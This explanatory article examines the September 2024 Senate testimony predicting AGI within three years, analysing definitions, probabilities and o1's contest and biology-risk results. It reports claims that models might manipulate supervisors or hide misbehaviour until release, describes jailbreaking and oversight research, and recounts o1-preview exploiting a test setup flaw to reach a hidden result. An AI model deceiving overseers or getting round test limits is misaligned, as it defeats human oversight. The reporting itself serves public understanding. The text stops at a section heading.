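# The September 2024 Senate testimony that AGI could arrive within three years

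## The hearing and its four witnesses

On 17 September 2024, four people who had worked at or helped govern large technology companies testified about artificial intelligence before a US Senate subcommittee. One of their subjects was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI about as capable as a human across most kinds of work. William Saunders, a former researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it was plausible that a developer could build AGI "in as little as three years". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said some people inside the leading AI companies expected AGI in one to three years.

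Only those two gave dates. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, did not share the forecast and questioned the idea behind it, saying she did not know what human-level intelligence would mean for an AI system. David Evan Harris, formerly of Facebook and its parent company, Meta, thought the date might matter little to lawmakers. Toner was reporting what other people expected, and added that she did not know how long there was to prepare. Only one witness, formerly of OpenAI, gave three years as his own estimate, so a headline saying that former OpenAI and Google staff predicted AGI within three years would be wrong.

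### Why the senators called the hearing

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The week before the hearing, Blumenthal said in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that its purpose was to explore guardrails against the harms of AI and draw on the witnesses' firsthand experience of the industry. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in the 2023–2024 Congress. The hearing, titled "Insiders' Perspectives", began at 2 pm in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

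The witnesses at the first hearing of the series, in May 2023, were Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; an IBM executive; and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. Executives from Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia testified at later hearings. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six hearings, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Their subjects ranged from general rules for AI to journalism and election deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). She concludes that the technology industry dominated the series and that senators tended to adopt its claims but drop the qualifications.

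Hawley opened the sixth hearing with a similar complaint. He said executives with a large financial interest in AI had given the subcommittee rosy predictions, and he wanted to test those against the views of people with less reason to cheerlead. He later read aloud one such assurance, Altman's testimony that OpenAI tests each new system extensively before release and brings in outside experts to review it, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but she had doubts about what such a statement leaves open, such as who decides how much testing is enough and whether a safety team joins a project at the start or a couple of weeks before launch.

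Blumenthal's second reason was social media. He thought Congress had trusted those companies to police themselves and then acted too late, and he feared it would do the same with AI. He and Hawley had already drafted a framework for an AI law, and he hoped the testimony would make other senators feel some urgency about it.

The four witnesses took an oath, gave short opening statements and submitted longer written ones for the record. Each senator then had five minutes for questions. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, lists seven senators who took part. AGI took up a fairly small part of the afternoon. Most of the questions in *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) concern more immediate issues: election deepfakes, licences for AI developers, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and sexual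 images of children. The question of when AI would be as smart as people came only at the very end, when Blumenthal asked it and told the witnesses they did not have to answer.

Saunders was under oath to be truthful about what he had seen at OpenAI and what he believed. The oath matters more for his account of OpenAI than for his forecast, which could be sincere and still wrong.

### What each witness had been in a position to see

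Saunders had the closest view of the technology. He worked at OpenAI for three years as a member of technical staff and resigned in February 2024. He was on the alignment team, later the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to understand and control AI systems. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024) describes long periods when security flaws would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass the company's access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He told the senators that OpenAI often settled a release date with customers first and then fitted the safety work into the remaining time. Security measures that might slow researchers down met resistance because the company wanted to protect what it called research velocity.

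An outsider could hardly make these observations. Saunders attached to his testimony an open letter that he had signed with other current and former employees of AI companies. The signatories argue that the companies know a good deal about the capabilities and limits of their systems that the public does not, and have only weak obligations to share it with governments. That is a fair reason to call insiders as witnesses, but it is a weaker one for events after they left. Saunders had left OpenAI seven months before the hearing, before the company announced o1, the new model he cited as a sign of rapid progress.

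Toner had worked on AI policy for eight years, had lived in San Francisco and Beijing, and in 2019 had helped found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. While working there full-time, she served from 2021 to November 2023 on the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI. A member of that board hears from executives about plans and risks but does not build or test models. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) bases its account of what company staff expected on her board seat, her research and years of contact with people across the industry.

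Toner was on OpenAI's board when it removed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within days OpenAI agreed to take him back under a largely new board. Toner gave up her seat as part of that settlement. In 2024 she said publicly that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and Hawley asked her to elaborate at the hearing.

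Confidentiality limited her answer, but she named the joint deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate on safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models in its products. Citing public reports, she said that in the board's early days Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. In her written testimony, she concluded from this that internal guardrails are fragile "when money is on the line".

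More people left OpenAI over safety in 2024, including Saunders and Jan Leike, who headed the Superalignment team and had managed Saunders for much of his time there. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival developer, and wrote on leaving that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time. The team no longer existed by the day of the hearing, and Saunders told the subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. OpenAI had nobody on the panel, though Saunders said he expected the company to answer that it was improving.

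Mitchell, a computer scientist with a doctorate in natural language generation (the production of text by machines), had worked at a different company in an earlier period. *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) recounts her work at Microsoft on systems that describe images in words, partly to help blind people. In 2015 she gave one system a series of photographs of an explosion at an oil storage terminal that had wounded dozens of people, and the system commented on how great it was. Its training data leaned towards cheerful captions. She dates her concern about the harms of AI to that episode.

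She joined Google in 2016 and started a team called Ethical AI, which she co-led with Timnit Gebru. In that role, she mostly saw how a large company rewards its staff. Promotions and raises went to people who launched things, so she and her colleagues turned good practice into something they could launch. They created the model card, a short document that sets out what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Model cards are now common across the industry.

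Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, though her written testimony does not mention the firing. According to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Her dismissal came a few months after Gebru's departure, which followed a dispute over a research paper on the risks of language models. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google insisted that she had resigned, according to Fortune (2021). Mitchell had publicly criticised Google's handling of the matter. By September 2024 she was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to use, and she testified in a personal capacity. She had left Google more than three and a half years earlier, before ChatGPT appeared.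 Her doubts about AGI rest on her work as a researcher and are not a report of what Google expected in 2024.

Harris worked at Facebook and then Meta from 2018 to 2023, on the civic integrity and responsible AI teams, neither of which survived. He helped counter election interference, protect public figures and direct research on the ethics of AI. He recalled an acquaintance telling him early on that they would never join such a team, because its successes are things that don't happen, which leaves nothing to put in a performance review. Mitchell said much the same of her own field. At the time of the hearing, Harris taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and advised a California group on technology and democracy. He is a sociologist by training, and he told the senators that his work had been on bias, deepfakes and harm to children, not AGI.

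During the questioning, Blumenthal said all four witnesses had left AI companies because of concerns about the companies' commitment to safety. Saunders gave that as his reason for resigning. The statement oversimplifies the departure of Toner, who lost her board seat in a fight over control of the company, and it does not describe how Mitchell's job ended. Harris did not give a reason for leaving Meta.

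Hawley was right that these witnesses had less to gain from optimism about AI than a chief executive does. But his argument doesn't address another source of bias. People who resign over the dangers of AGI are likely to think it is near, so a panel that includes them will tend to give shorter estimates than a random sample of company staff would.

### Two definitions of AGI

Saunders and Toner defined AGI differently. Saunders used the definition in OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles from 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He explained this as AI that can act on its own over long periods and do most jobs that humans can do. Toner defined AGI more loosely, as AI that is "roughly as smart as a human" in her written testimony and "roughly as smart or capable" at the hearing.

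An AI system might understand a small firm's accounts as well as its bookkeeper does, answer any question about them, explain odd entries, and match an ordinary person on most other questions that call for thought. By Toner's wording, this system is AGI, or close to it. But if someone has to hand it each invoice, remind it of what it decided last month and check whether it has finished, it cannot keep the books for a year by itself, and the firm still needs the bookkeeper. If it falls short in the same way at most other paid jobs, it is not AGI by OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to do the work better than people do.

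The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Software might keep a company's books all year without help, more accurately than the bookkeeper, and related software might do the same for most paid work. That would meet OpenAI's definition, or come close. But if none of this software could learn an unfamiliar card game, which the bookkeeper would learn in an evening, people could still dispute whether it met Toner's.

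So the two estimates may not refer to the same event. Saunders gave his three-year estimate in the same short statement as OpenAI's definition, and it is natural to read them together. Toner's estimate of one to three years came from unnamed people at several companies, who may not have shared a definition of AGI. Google's definition, for instance, which Leach presents alongside OpenAI's, describes AGI as AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain" and does not mention jobs.

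Toner wrote that experts disagree sharply about what would count as AGI. She argued that lawmakers do not need to settle the question, because billions of dollars and thousands of very able people are already going into machines that do a growing share of what only humans could do before. That seems like sound advice for a legislature, but it is less help to anyone who later wants to check the forecasts. If the first of the two bookkeeping systems existed in 2027, one reader could say that AGI had arrived on time and another that it had not, and each could cite a definition from the hearing.

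## What William Saunders said about three years

Saunders gave a three-year timeframe twice that afternoon. In his prepared statement, he said there were still "significant gaps to close" but he believed someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. Roughly two hours later, Blumenthal asked when AI would be as smart as people, and Saunders answered first. According to Hendrix, Saunders said he saw "at least a 10% chance" that within about three years there would be something that "could be catastrophically dangerous". He added that it would probably take longer.

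The word "plausible" is too vague to check against events because it covers anything from a small chance to a good one, and "as little as" gives only the early end of a range. Saunders's later answer is more useful because it puts the chance of AGI within three years at 10% or more, but below one half, since he said it would "probably" take longer.

### What the 10% refers to

Saunders's prepared statement is about AGI as OpenAI defines it, by how much paid work a system can do, but the 10% in his answer to Blumenthal is about danger. Blumenthal had asked about AI as smart as people, so the 10% is easily mistaken for the odds of AGI. *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (Haggstrom, 2024) quotes the answer and explains the word "this" in brackets as timelines to AGI. That is a fair guess at what Saunders had been thinking about, but it could lead readers to apply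 the 10% to AGI as well.

A system could be very dangerous and still be unable to do most jobs. Earlier in the hearing, Saunders gave two examples of dangerous systems: a model that helps novices make biological weapons, and one that carries out unprecedented cyberattacks. He also thought that AGI itself could cause catastrophic harm. If he was right, the chance of AGI within three years can't be higher than the chance of a catastrophically dangerous system, and it may be lower. For example, someone could consistently give the dangerous system a 12% chance and AGI a 5% chance.

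Saunders probably had something close to AGI in mind, since he was answering a question about it and used the same three years. But he never gave a 10% chance to either AGI or a catastrophe. He said "could be", and a developer who built such a system might notice the danger and keep it contained.

Saunders also didn't say how dangerous the system would have to be. He described his two examples as "high risk" under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to grade the risks of its models. The level above High is Critical. His August 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race* describes Critical systems as a danger to humanity as a whole. One example is a model that does AI research entirely by itself, setting off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. A High model might arrive well before a Critical one, so anyone scoring the forecast has to decide which level Saunders meant.

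The starting date is uncertain too. Saunders said there "was" a 10% chance when he thought about it, and added that he had not felt comfortable staying at a company that wouldn't take the possibility seriously. That sounds like his reasoning for resigning on 15 February 2024. The three years would end in February 2027 if counted from his resignation, or in September 2027 if counted from the hearing. Seven months is a small difference in a forecast that includes the word "about", but it could decide whether people call the forecast right or wrong.

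Saunders held a similar view before OpenAI announced o1. In August 2024, Marcus reported in *Scoop* that Saunders, whom he had interviewed the day before, thought it at least somewhat plausible that AGI would arrive in a few years. Marcus disagreed. In his essay, Saunders wrote that it was not clear when AGI would come, though a number of people would "throw around estimates" of a few years. So o1 may have made him more confident, but it was not the source of his estimate.

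Marcus also reported that Saunders's worry was not about any particular technology OpenAI was about to release. Saunders never claimed to have seen something in the laboratory that the public hasn't, though people may assume this of an insider with a short timeline. His estimate seems to have come from watching the field's progress and from the talk around him, and his colleagues' guesses may have influenced his own. He wrote in the essay that he wanted principles to guide him even when the people around him had subtly biased him.

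### What a 10% chance implies

Saunders did not say how the chance would change after three years. The simplest assumption is a constant yearly chance, p. The chance that the system does not arrive within three years is then (1 − p)³ = 0.9, so p is about 3.5%. At that rate, the total chance reaches one half after almost 20 years, or around 2044 counting from the hearing. Someone could therefore agree with Saunders's estimate and still think there is an even chance that the system will take about 20 years or longer.

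But 10% was his minimum. The results change quickly if the real figure was higher:

| Chance within 3 years | Chance each year | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Time until the chance reaches one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 16% | 30% | about 20 years |
| 20% | 7.2% | 31% | 52% | about 9 years |
| 30% | 11.2% | 45% | 70% | about 6 years |

Near the end of his answer, Saunders said that if it wasn't three years, it would be five years or ten. That doesn't fit well with a steady 3.5% chance each year, which leaves a 70% chance that the system still hasn't arrived after ten years. For the total probability to reach 50% within ten years, the yearly chance would have to rise to about 8% from the fourth year on. To reach 50% within five years, it would have to rise to about 25% in the fourth and fifth years.

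Some rise in the yearly chance would be reasonable. A constant chance suits events that give no warning, such as a lightning strike on a particular house. If researchers are steadily closing the gaps that Saunders mentioned, the chance of success should go up as fewer remain. It could also go down if current methods stop working and nobody finds better ones. Or he may have had a figure nearer 20% for three years in mind, which gives about even odds within ten years without any rise.

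Saunders probably hadn't worked any of this out. He was arguing that Congress should prepare, and he named five and ten years as timelines that would still call for rules. His remark is poor evidence of when he thought dangerous AI was most likely to arrive, though it is good evidence that he thought it was coming.

### Why an early date worried him

Saunders was willing to act on the event even if it was unlikely. In his essay, he notes that before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and end all life on Earth. He says that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would likely have been too high. A dangerous AI system might never do any harm. But if there were a 10% chance of such a system being built, and a 1% chance that it would then cause a disaster on that scale, the overall chance of disaster would also be 1 in 1,000.

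In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team Saunders would work in and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured. The deadline, July 2027, was close to the end of Saunders's three-year window. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive "this decade". A footnote explained that superintelligence meant a much higher level of capability than AGI, and that OpenAI had chosen the harder target because it was so unsure how fast AI would develop.

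The team's problem comes from the way developers train their models. Human supervisors reward a model when it appears to be doing the right thing. This works as long as the supervisors can tell good work from bad, but a model that is better than they are at the task could earn the reward with work that only looks right. Saunders told the senators that future systems might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors, or hide misbehaviour until after release. OpenAI had acknowledged a year earlier that its existing methods relied on human supervision and would not scale to superintelligence.

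The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do much of the remaining research. To train that system, people would need other AI models to help them judge work too hard to judge alone. The team would also automatically search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models and check whether its tests detected them.

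Saunders worked on parts of this problem himself. He described his job in *William_S's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong. He first helped develop a technique in which language models point out mistakes in other models' output. Then he worked on getting models to explain the internal features of other models, which are patterns of activity that researchers try to match with meanings. By the end, he managed four people, and their work led to a tool that OpenAI released.

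OpenAI's plan also makes his estimate look less eccentric. The plan required OpenAI to have an automated researcher before July 2027. Such a system does one job, so it is not AGI, but it would be a large step toward it. However, a target is weaker evidence than a forecast, and OpenAI called this one incredibly ambitious and said it might not succeed.

Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team and wrote the announcement. Fortune (2024) reported in May that both were leaving, less than a year into the team's four-year schedule. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's reasons two days later. By the hearing, the team that was meant to have an answer by July 2027 no longer existed, and Saunders still saw at least a 10% chance that a dangerous system would arrive at about that time.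 He did not tell the senators how much of the promised computing power the team had received, so his testimony doesn't show whether OpenAI broke that promise.

### Security and testing

When Blumenthal asked about Leike's warnings, Saunders listed what a company would need before it could handle a dangerous model. The first was security, because otherwise someone could steal the model before anyone knew what it could do. The company would then need a safe way to release a model that many people want for good purposes and a few could use to build a weapon. He said nobody had one, because users could get every existing system to ignore its restrictions, a practice called jailbreaking. Finally, the company would need a way to control models smarter than the people supervising them. If AGI arrived early, there would be less time to do all of this.

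His claim that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could at times have stolen GPT-4 suggests that the company had not managed even the security part. But he didn't say when this was possible, what the security flaws were or whether anyone had exploited them. He was also describing what employees could do, and a foreign government with no one inside the company might have found the theft harder. OpenAI or an outside auditor with access to its records could confirm or refute the claim, but the public can't do so from the testimony alone.

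Saunders said OpenAI had pioneered parts of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put speed of release ahead of rigour. He feared that hurried tests would miss a dangerous capability in a later, more capable model.

Even a good test does little if the company can ignore the result, and Saunders's essay describes an argument inside OpenAI about this problem. The first draft of the Preparedness Framework did not specify whether the company would release a model it knew was at the Critical level. A senior executive asked Saunders, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release such a model. He and several colleagues pressed for a promise not to release High or Critical models unless the company could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. He remained uneasy because the chief executive would be the main judge of whether a model was safe enough and could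 overrule the company's safety advisers.

Saunders had planned to leave quietly. OpenAI then asked him, like other departing employees, to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who refused stood to lose their shares, in some cases worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred people from saying they had signed it. Saunders wrote that this broke his trust completely. He acknowledged that OpenAI had taken steps to undo the agreements, but only after they became public and the company came under heavy pressure. His willingness to speak despite this is a good reason to think he was sincere.

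### The estimate in 2025

In February 2025, several Spanish-language outlets ran stories about Saunders, one with a headline that translates as "We are less than three years from catastrophe". OECD's *Former OpenAI Engineer Warns of Impending AI Catastrophe* (2025), a page in its AI incident monitor, lists these stories. According to the page's summary, which is labelled as AI-generated, Saunders predicted that a significant AI incident may occur within three years without proper controls.

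If this was a new estimate, it moved the end of the window to February 2028 and changed the predicted event from a dangerous system to actual harm. But the outlets may well have been reworking what he said in 2024. Some of the stories feature his comparison of OpenAI with the Titanic, which he had already made on a podcast the previous July. Windows Central quoted him at the time as saying he had sometimes asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Neither the headlines nor the summary mention the 10%, or his view that it would probably take longer than three years.

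## The o1 model as evidence that AGI was near

Saunders cited OpenAI's o1 to the senators as a sign of rapid progress. OpenAI had announced the model on 12 September 2024, five days before the hearing. His written testimony said the new system "leaps from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal" at an international computer science competition he had spent years training for in high school. He added that it had outperformed him in an area relevant to his own job. His three-year estimate came in the next sentence.

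He did not name the competition, but the details match the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for high school students. OpenAI had entered a version of o1 that summer. The result was impressive, but under the contest's rules it was well short of a gold medal.

### How o1 differed from earlier chatbots

Earlier chatbots such as GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that o1 was compared with, usually started answering immediately. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), explains that o1 first works through the problem at length in writing. In this chain of thought, it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again, but users see only a summary.

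People could already ask older chatbots to show their working, but OpenAI changed the training, using reinforcement learning to make the model better at this kind of reasoning. The company published few details, but in general the method has a model attempt many problems and rewards the attempts that succeed, which makes the reasoning in those attempts more likely the next time. For example, a model that often gets the right answer after checking its arithmetic will learn to check its arithmetic more often.

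This gave OpenAI two ways to improve a model. It could train the model for longer or let it think for longer about each question. The launch post has a chart for each method, and both show accuracy on the AIME, a difficult maths exam for American high school students, rising steadily with computing power. OpenAI also wrote that the limits on scaling this approach were quite different from those on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. So even people who thought pretraining was nearing its limits now had a reason to expect more progress.

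But the charts show computing power on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount. A steady rise on such a chart means that each further gain requires several times as much computing power as the one before. Progress could continue while budgets were growing fast, then slow down when that growth stopped. OpenAI made these measurements itself and published them as part of a product launch.

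The gains were large but uneven. GPT-4o solved 12% of the AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74%. On a set of very hard science questions, the score rose from 60% to 93% in physics but only from 62% to 69% in biology. OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the early version of o1 it released to the public. People preferred o1-preview by a large margin for maths and coding, but not for some language tasks.

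### The 2024 Olympiad

The system that competed at the Olympiad was o1-ioi, a version of o1 that OpenAI had trained further on programming. It was a different model from the o1-preview that the public could use. Like the human contestants, o1-ioi had ten hours to solve six problems and could submit up to 50 programs for each. It scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the 49th percentile. The threshold for gold was about 360. The system narrowly missed a bronze medal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025).

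OpenAI also reported a score of 362.14, just above the gold threshold, when it allowed the system 10,000 submissions per problem. This is almost certainly the gold medal Saunders had in mind.

The extra submissions make a big difference because each Olympiad problem has several subtasks, and contestants keep their best score on each one. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a correct program for some subtask. If it submits 50 of its programs at random, the chance that at least one is correct is about 5%. If it submits 10,000, at least one is almost certain to be correct. The system is no better at programming in the second case, and it relies on the contest's grader to identify the correct program.

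The system was limited to 50 submissions, so it had to choose its best programs itself. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the procedure. For each subtask, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs and a set of test inputs to run them on. The system grouped programs that gave the same outputs and ranked the groups with a formula based partly on how their programs did on the tests. It then submitted the top program from the top group, starting with the hardest subtasks. OpenAI's staff designed this procedure and tuned it on problems from earlier Olympiads.

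Fifty random submissions would have scored 156 points on average, and the selection procedure added 57. Raising the limit to 10,000 submissions added another 149. It seems that o1-ioi could write programs worth those 149 points but couldn't tell which ones they were. That would be a serious weakness in a job, because a programmer who hands over 10,000 programs, only one of which works, leaves most of the work to someone else.

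The other half of Saunders's claim, that OpenAI's systems had previously failed to qualify, is harder to trace to a source. The launch post doesn't mention an earlier model trying to qualify for the IOI. It does describe results on the AIME, a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-4o solved fewer than two of the 15 problems, while o1 solved 13.9 when OpenAI picked the best of 1,000 attempts, which was above the cutoff. Saunders may have confused the two contests, or he may only have meant that older models were too weak to compete.

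If he meant the latter, he had a point. OpenAI also simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. GPT-4o did better than 11% of human competitors and o1-ioi did better than 93%. An accurate version of Saunders's sentence would still have described a very large jump by OpenAI's systems, from near the bottom of a strong field to near the top on one website, and to the middle at the Olympiad.

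### Later contest results

What Saunders said of o1 soon became true of other models. In its February 2025 paper, OpenAI reported giving the same six Olympiad problems to o3, o1's successor. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64 points, well above the gold threshold. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing power to write.

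The model had also learned to check its own work. For some problems, it wrote a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then compared that program's outputs with those of its faster one. This did much of what OpenAI's staff had designed by hand for o1-ioi. So further training of the same general kind had reduced the weakness that had kept o1-ioi from winning a gold medal. OpenAI ran the test itself after the contest, though the company said that the model's training data ended before the Olympiad and that it had searched that data for the problems.

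OpenAI competed live in the 2025 Olympiad, in an online track for AI systems. The Decoder reports that its system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, under the same time limit and the same limit of 50 submissions. This time OpenAI used several general-purpose models, none of them trained for the contest. One had recently reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another model helped choose what to submit.

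Other developers got similar results. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Like OpenAI in 2024, they generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour and chose which to submit. Their result makes it less likely that OpenAI's success depended on an undisclosed trick.

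A year later, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reported that a system scored 535.4 out of 600 at the 2026 Olympiad, under the same time and submission limits as the human contestants. The best human score was 498.27, a figure also reported in People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Unlike OpenAI's 2025 entry, this system was built for the contest.

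| System | Olympiad | Submissions per problem | Result | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 2024, live | 50 | 213 points | about 360 |
| o1-ioi | 2024, relaxed rules | 10,000 | 362.14 points | about 360 |
| o3 | 2024, tested afterwards | 50 | 395.64 points | about 360 |
| OpenAI's general-purpose models | 2025, live | 50 | behind five of 330 humans | 438.3 |
| Ginsburg's specialised system | 2026, live | same limit as humans | 535.4 points | 361.12 |

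Repeated attempts still account for much of a contest score. Ginsburg also trained a smaller model, which scored 291 points on the 2025 problems by itself and 468 when it could generate, evaluate and improve many solutions.

### What the biology tests found

Saunders also told the senators that o1 was the first system to show steps towards biological weapons risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI reported something similar in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. It rated o1 "medium" for this kind of risk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. OpenAI reasoned that such experts already know a great deal and that non-experts could not use the model to create a biological threat.

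*OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a LessWrong post by an employee of the funder Open Philanthropy, examines the evidence for this rating. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Under the Preparedness Framework at the time, a model was a medium risk if it gave existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat, and a high risk if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. OpenAI's promise to reduce the danger before release did not cover medium-risk models.

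The medium rating rested on a finding that o1-preview was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning an attack. GPT-4o had not passed that bar, and OpenAI had rated it low. For novices, OpenAI argued that making a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. It was still developing a laboratory test of this when it released o1-preview, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests:

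| Subject of the test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | 57% | 81% | about 79%, with Google |
| Practical knowledge that papers leave out | 67% | 69% | not reported |
| Working out the results of DNA cloning | about 39% | 39% | about 60% |

The LessWrong post argues that these results cannot show whether o1-preview would help a novice. It did about as well as experts at finding mistakes, which does not suggest that it would be useless in a laboratory. It did worse than experts on cloning, but it had to answer each question in one go and without the software that experts use. A novice could break the problem into parts and ask about each one.

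OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes an experiment with a model that preceded o1. OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about creating a biological threat using the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o that did not refuse dangerous questions. According to the LessWrong post's interpretation of the results, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with a model, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. So novices with a model could already outscore experts who had only the internet, but the experiment didn't test whether those novices could do the laboratory work.

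Saunders correctly limited the finding to experts and planning, but it is evidence of danger and only weak evidence of how close AGI was. The system card's rating for "model autonomy", the risk from a model acting on its own, is more relevant to that question. The Decoder reports that OpenAI rated o1 low in this category. The rating didn't test whether o1 could hold a job, but autonomy is part of OpenAI's definition of AGI, and the company's own safety tests had found little sign of dangerous autonomy in o1.

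### From contest scores to AGI

Saunders did not explain how o1 supported his estimate. To get from a programming contest to AGI within three years, he would need something like these four claims:

1. o1 was much more capable than the models before it.
2. The method behind it would keep producing gains.
3. Those gains would spread from contests and exams to most paid work.
4. All this would happen fast enough to close the remaining gaps in about three years.

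The o1 model was a real advance in ability, though it fell short of a gold medal. In September 2024, the evidence that further gains would follow came mainly from OpenAI's charts, but contest results over the next two years strongly support that prediction. The claim that the gains would spread to most paid work is much harder to defend.

Olympiad contestants have less than two hours per problem, the question contains everything they need, and a computer can mark the answer. Saunders's own job was leading research on the inner workings of language models. No computer could mark a day of that work, and it might take months to find out whether a line of research had been worth pursuing. A model that beat him at contest programming was therefore better than him at only a small part of his job.

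This difference affects training as well as tests. Reinforcement learning requires checking which attempts succeeded, many thousands of times, and this costs much less when a computer can check the answers than when people have to judge them. The method should therefore work best on the kinds of task that also make convenient benchmarks. Benchmark scores would then rise faster than ability at other work, and anyone extrapolating from them would expect AGI too soon. The launch results are consistent with this, showing huge gains in maths and no clear gain on some language tasks.

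Two years later, AI systems could beat the world's best contest programmers but had not replaced programmers. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithmic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. It also says that human programmers aren't obsolete, at least not yet.

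Saunders's defenders could answer that o1's method improved quickly and applied broadly. In 2024, OpenAI needed a specially trained model and a hand-built procedure to reach the middle of the field at the Olympiad. A year later, general-purpose models came close to the top. In 2025, GPT-5 also solved 11 of the 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, a major programming contest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. Even in 2024, o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects of a broad academic exam.

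The models also improved at more realistic programming. OpenAI's 2025 paper reports results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. o1-preview scored about 8 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, o1 almost 9 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 almost 23 points higher than o1. In one of the safety tests, o1-preview also got around an obstacle that nobody had planned. It was meant to break into a program to find a hidden piece of text, but this turned out to be impossible. It instead used a mistake in the test system's setup to start a modified copy of the program that printed the text.

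This is a good reply to anyone who thinks o1 had only learned to win contests. It is less convincing about most paid work, because a computer can still check the answers to nearly all of these tasks. Mathematical proofs are closer to ordinary work, since people usually have to judge them. When OpenAI announced its mathematics result in 2025, it claimed that new techniques had made models much better at tasks whose results are hard to verify. If true, this would answer the objection directly. In the LessWrong discussion *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, one commenter was willing to believe the contest result but was very sceptical of this claim.

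Even if the gains spread, contest scores couldn't show how long that would take. A percentile measures the share of human competitors a system beats, which can't be converted into the share of the world's jobs it could do. Saunders acknowledged significant gaps but did not list them, so the senators could not judge whether three years was enough to close them.

He only called the date plausible, so he didn't need to be confident about every step. Suppose someone accepts that o1 was a large jump and gives even odds to each of three further steps: the gains will continue, they will then spread to most work, and this will happen within three years. That puts the chance of AGI by then at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Someone who agrees on the rest but gives the gains only a 10% chance of spreading gets 2.5%. Both estimates are consistent with the launch post, which didn't measure how well o1 did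 at work that a computer can't grade.

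## What Helen Toner said company staff expected

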